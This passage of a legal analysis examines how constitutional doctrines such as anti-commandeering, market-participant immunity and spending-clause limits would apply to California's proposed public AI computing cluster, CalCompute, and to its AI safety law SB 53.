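The argument fails for a ban aimed at states alone, or at least goes beyond what the Court decided. The records law also restricted private companies that resold the information. South Carolina had argued that Congress could regulate states only through laws that also apply to private parties, and the Court didn't decide whether that was right because the records law applied to both. In *Murphy* the Court said the principle covers cases where Congress "evenhandedly regulates an activity in which both States and private actors engage". The hypothetical ban is not evenhanded, because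 Amazon could keep its clusters and California could not.

*Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985) raises the same issue. A public bus authority in Texas argued that federal overtime rules could not apply to it because local transit was a traditional function of government. The Supreme Court disagreed, 5–4, and overruled an earlier case that had protected such functions. The authority faced the same obligations as hundreds of thousands of other employers.

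California therefore could not escape a general federal law by claiming that public computing is a special function of government. But under the Court's reasoning, an opponent also could not argue that computing falls outside the proper functions of government. The Court wrote that, within the authority the Constitution leaves them, states "must be equally free to engage in any activity that their citizens choose". It pointed out that today's traditional function was often "yesterday's suspect innovation", and that governments had taken over once-private functions such as education.

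In *Garcia*, the Court also reasoned that states' main protection from Congress is political, which is less helpful to California. On this view, states' senators and representatives can defeat bad bills or obtain exemptions, and judges should rarely second-guess the result. The 99 to 1 vote against the AI moratorium in 2025 is a good example of this protection. Later cases, including *Murphy*, show that the Court still enforces some limits itself, so *Garcia* would not protect a direct order to states from being struck down, but it does make an evenhanded law very difficult to challenge.

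An evenhanded law could still burden CalCompute heavily. Congress could require a federal licence for any cluster above a certain size, make every operator record who its customers are, or set costly security standards. California would have to comply or keep the cluster small. Such a law might burden a university more than a large cloud company that employs hundreds of security staff, but *Condon* and *Garcia* give California little basis for an exemption.

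### Access rules: managing a cluster or regulating developers

Once CalCompute had users, disputes would more likely be about its rules than about whether it can exist. Two labor cases show how courts distinguish a state managing its own project from one regulating a market.

In *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*, a Massachusetts agency responsible for cleaning up the harbor required contractors on the project to accept a labor agreement negotiated with construction unions, which included a promise not to strike. Non-union contractors argued that federal labor law preempted the requirement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that federal law let a private owner make such a deal to get a building finished on time, and that a state agency doing the same thing for the same reason was not regulating.

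Wisconsin lost the earlier case, *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986). The state refused to buy from any company that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. Wisconsin said it was only choosing its suppliers, but the Court found that the policy's real purpose was to punish lawbreakers. The policy was unrelated to how well a company would perform its contract, and federal law already penalized those violations.

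The test that emerges is whether a rule serves the state's interest in its own project or tries to change what companies do elsewhere. Applied to possible access rules for CalCompute, it gives these results:

| Access rule | Closer precedent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may scan each job for malware | *Boston Harbor* | The rule protects the machines and their other users |
| Anyone given free computing time must publish the results | *Boston Harbor* | A private foundation could ask for the same thing in return for a grant |
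| A start-up must test its model before selling it | Unclear | The work happens on the cluster, but the rule governs a later product |
| A company that has broken SB 53's reporting rules three times gets no computing time | *Gould* | The rule punishes conduct that has nothing to do with the cluster |

California's reason for the testing rule, which also caused difficulty under the House moratorium, would matter. If the university wanted to avoid blame for a dangerous model trained on its machines, that would be an owner's concern, which a commercial cloud company might share. If legislators said they were using the cluster to raise safety standards across the industry, opponents could cite that as evidence that *Gould* applies.

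These precedents may not fit CalCompute exactly, partly because Massachusetts and Wisconsin were buyers and CalCompute would be a supplier. If it gave away computing time, it would also look less like an ordinary business, since private companies rarely do that for long. Courts could still treat the state as an owner.

Both decisions interpret what Congress meant to preempt in labor law, so they don't stop Congress from preempting more. The FRONTIER Act would override any "other requirement" that imposes new obligations on AI developers in certain areas. *Boston Harbor* would help California argue that a term in a computing contract is not such a requirement. That argument would fail if Congress expressly included the terms on which states supply computing power. *Murphy* would probably not help California then, because a developer would have a federal right to use the cluster free of those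 terms.

### Favoring Californian users

If CalCompute gave Californian researchers priority, as the state's taxpayers might reasonably expect, a company in Nevada could challenge this under the dormant Commerce Clause.

*Reeves, Inc. v. Stake* (1980) is strong authority for California. South Dakota had built a cement plant because private suppliers could not meet the region's needs. For 20 years, Reeves, a Wyoming company, bought about 95 percent of its cement from the plant. When cement ran short in 1978, the plant supplied South Dakotans first, and Reeves had to cut its production sharply. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a state selling its own product may choose its customers as a private seller can.

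CalCompute resembles the cement plant in almost every way that mattered to the Court. California would also spend its own money to make something scarce and useful, then give its residents priority. It would not stop Nevada from building a cluster or private cloud companies from serving Nevadans.

The protection is weaker when a state tries to control what happens after the sale. In *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska sold timber from state land on condition that buyers process it in Alaska. Four justices concluded that a state may not use its position as a seller to control a later stage of the business that it takes no part in. CalCompute could therefore probably reserve its chips for Californians, but it would run a much greater risk by requiring a start-up to keep its future staff in California or to offer the finished model there first.

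*Reeves* also applies only where Congress has been silent. Congress could pass a law requiring all publicly funded clusters to admit researchers from every state, or attach that rule to a construction grant. California would then have to rely on *Murphy* and *Condon* instead of *Reeves*, and argue over whether the law treated states and private owners alike.

### Conditions on federal money

Congress can often use conditions on federal funding to get states to do what it cannot order them to do. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) concerned a federal law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota argued that the Constitution left the drinking age to the states. The Supreme Court upheld the law because a state remained free to refuse the money, and it did not decide whether Congress could have set a drinking age directly.

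The Court listed several limits. Spending must serve the general welfare, and Congress must state any condition clearly enough for a state to know what it is accepting. The condition must relate to the purpose of the money, and it must not make a state do something unconstitutional. The financial pressure must not amount to compulsion.

The main gap in CalCompute's constitutional protection is Congress's power, under *Dole*, to attach conditions to federal grants. For example, Congress might offer grants for university supercomputers only to states that do not run their own public AI clusters. A direct ban on such clusters would probably fail under *Murphy*, but this condition would have a good chance of surviving because it would be clear, it would concern the same subject as the grants, and a state could decline. California could still build CalCompute, but it would lose the federal grants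 if it did.

Conditions aimed at SB 53's safety duties vary more in how closely they relate to the funding. A promise not to regulate AI developers is fairly closely related to a grant for AI research, but much less so to broadband money. In *Dole* the Court thought the drinking age was directly related to safe highways, and a comparable link between rural internet cables and reports on catastrophic AI risk is hard to find. But the Court did not say how close the relationship must be, and courts have rarely struck down a condition solely because the relationship was too weak.

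*National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) is the main case on compulsion. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income people, and a state that refused to take part could have lost all its existing Medicaid money. Seven justices found this coercive. The threatened funds made up more than 10 percent of the average state's budget, while South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget in *Dole*.

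California's position on broadband funding is much closer to South Dakota's. Its entire original BEAD allocation was $1.86 billion, payable over several years, and losing all of it would amount to less than 1 percent of the more than $300 billion the state spends each year. The coercion argument would be stronger if many agencies imposed the same condition at once, because the University of California alone wins billions of dollars a year in federal research awards. It would also be stronger if Congress threatened money from an old program to make states join a new one, which troubled the justices in *Sebelius*. The Court has not set a percentage at which pressure becomes compulsion.

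The conditions in Executive Order 14365 have a different weakness because the president wrote them, while *Dole* is about what Congress may demand. An agency needs statutory authority to add a condition, and the statute that created BEAD does not mention state AI laws. California could argue that it had no clear notice of such a condition when it joined the program. That argument would be weaker for a new grant if Congress had given the agency broad discretion over its terms and the agency announced the condition before anyone applied.

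The Supreme Court (2026) reinforced the rule that Congress cannot use its spending power to bind people or entities without their "knowing and voluntary consent". It held that the limits in *Dole* apply in addition to this more basic rule. Louisiana's corrections department had accepted federal money on condition that it respect prisoners' religious rights. Landor, a prisoner there, wanted to sue individual employees, but the department's promise did not make them liable.

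That rule could matter if the University of California accepted a federal CalCompute grant that carried a condition about state AI laws. California could argue that the university's signature does not bind the Attorney General. The federal government would reply that both are parts of one state, unlike the department and its employees in the Louisiana case. Even if California won that argument, the federal agency could withhold the grant until someone with authority over SB 53 also signed.
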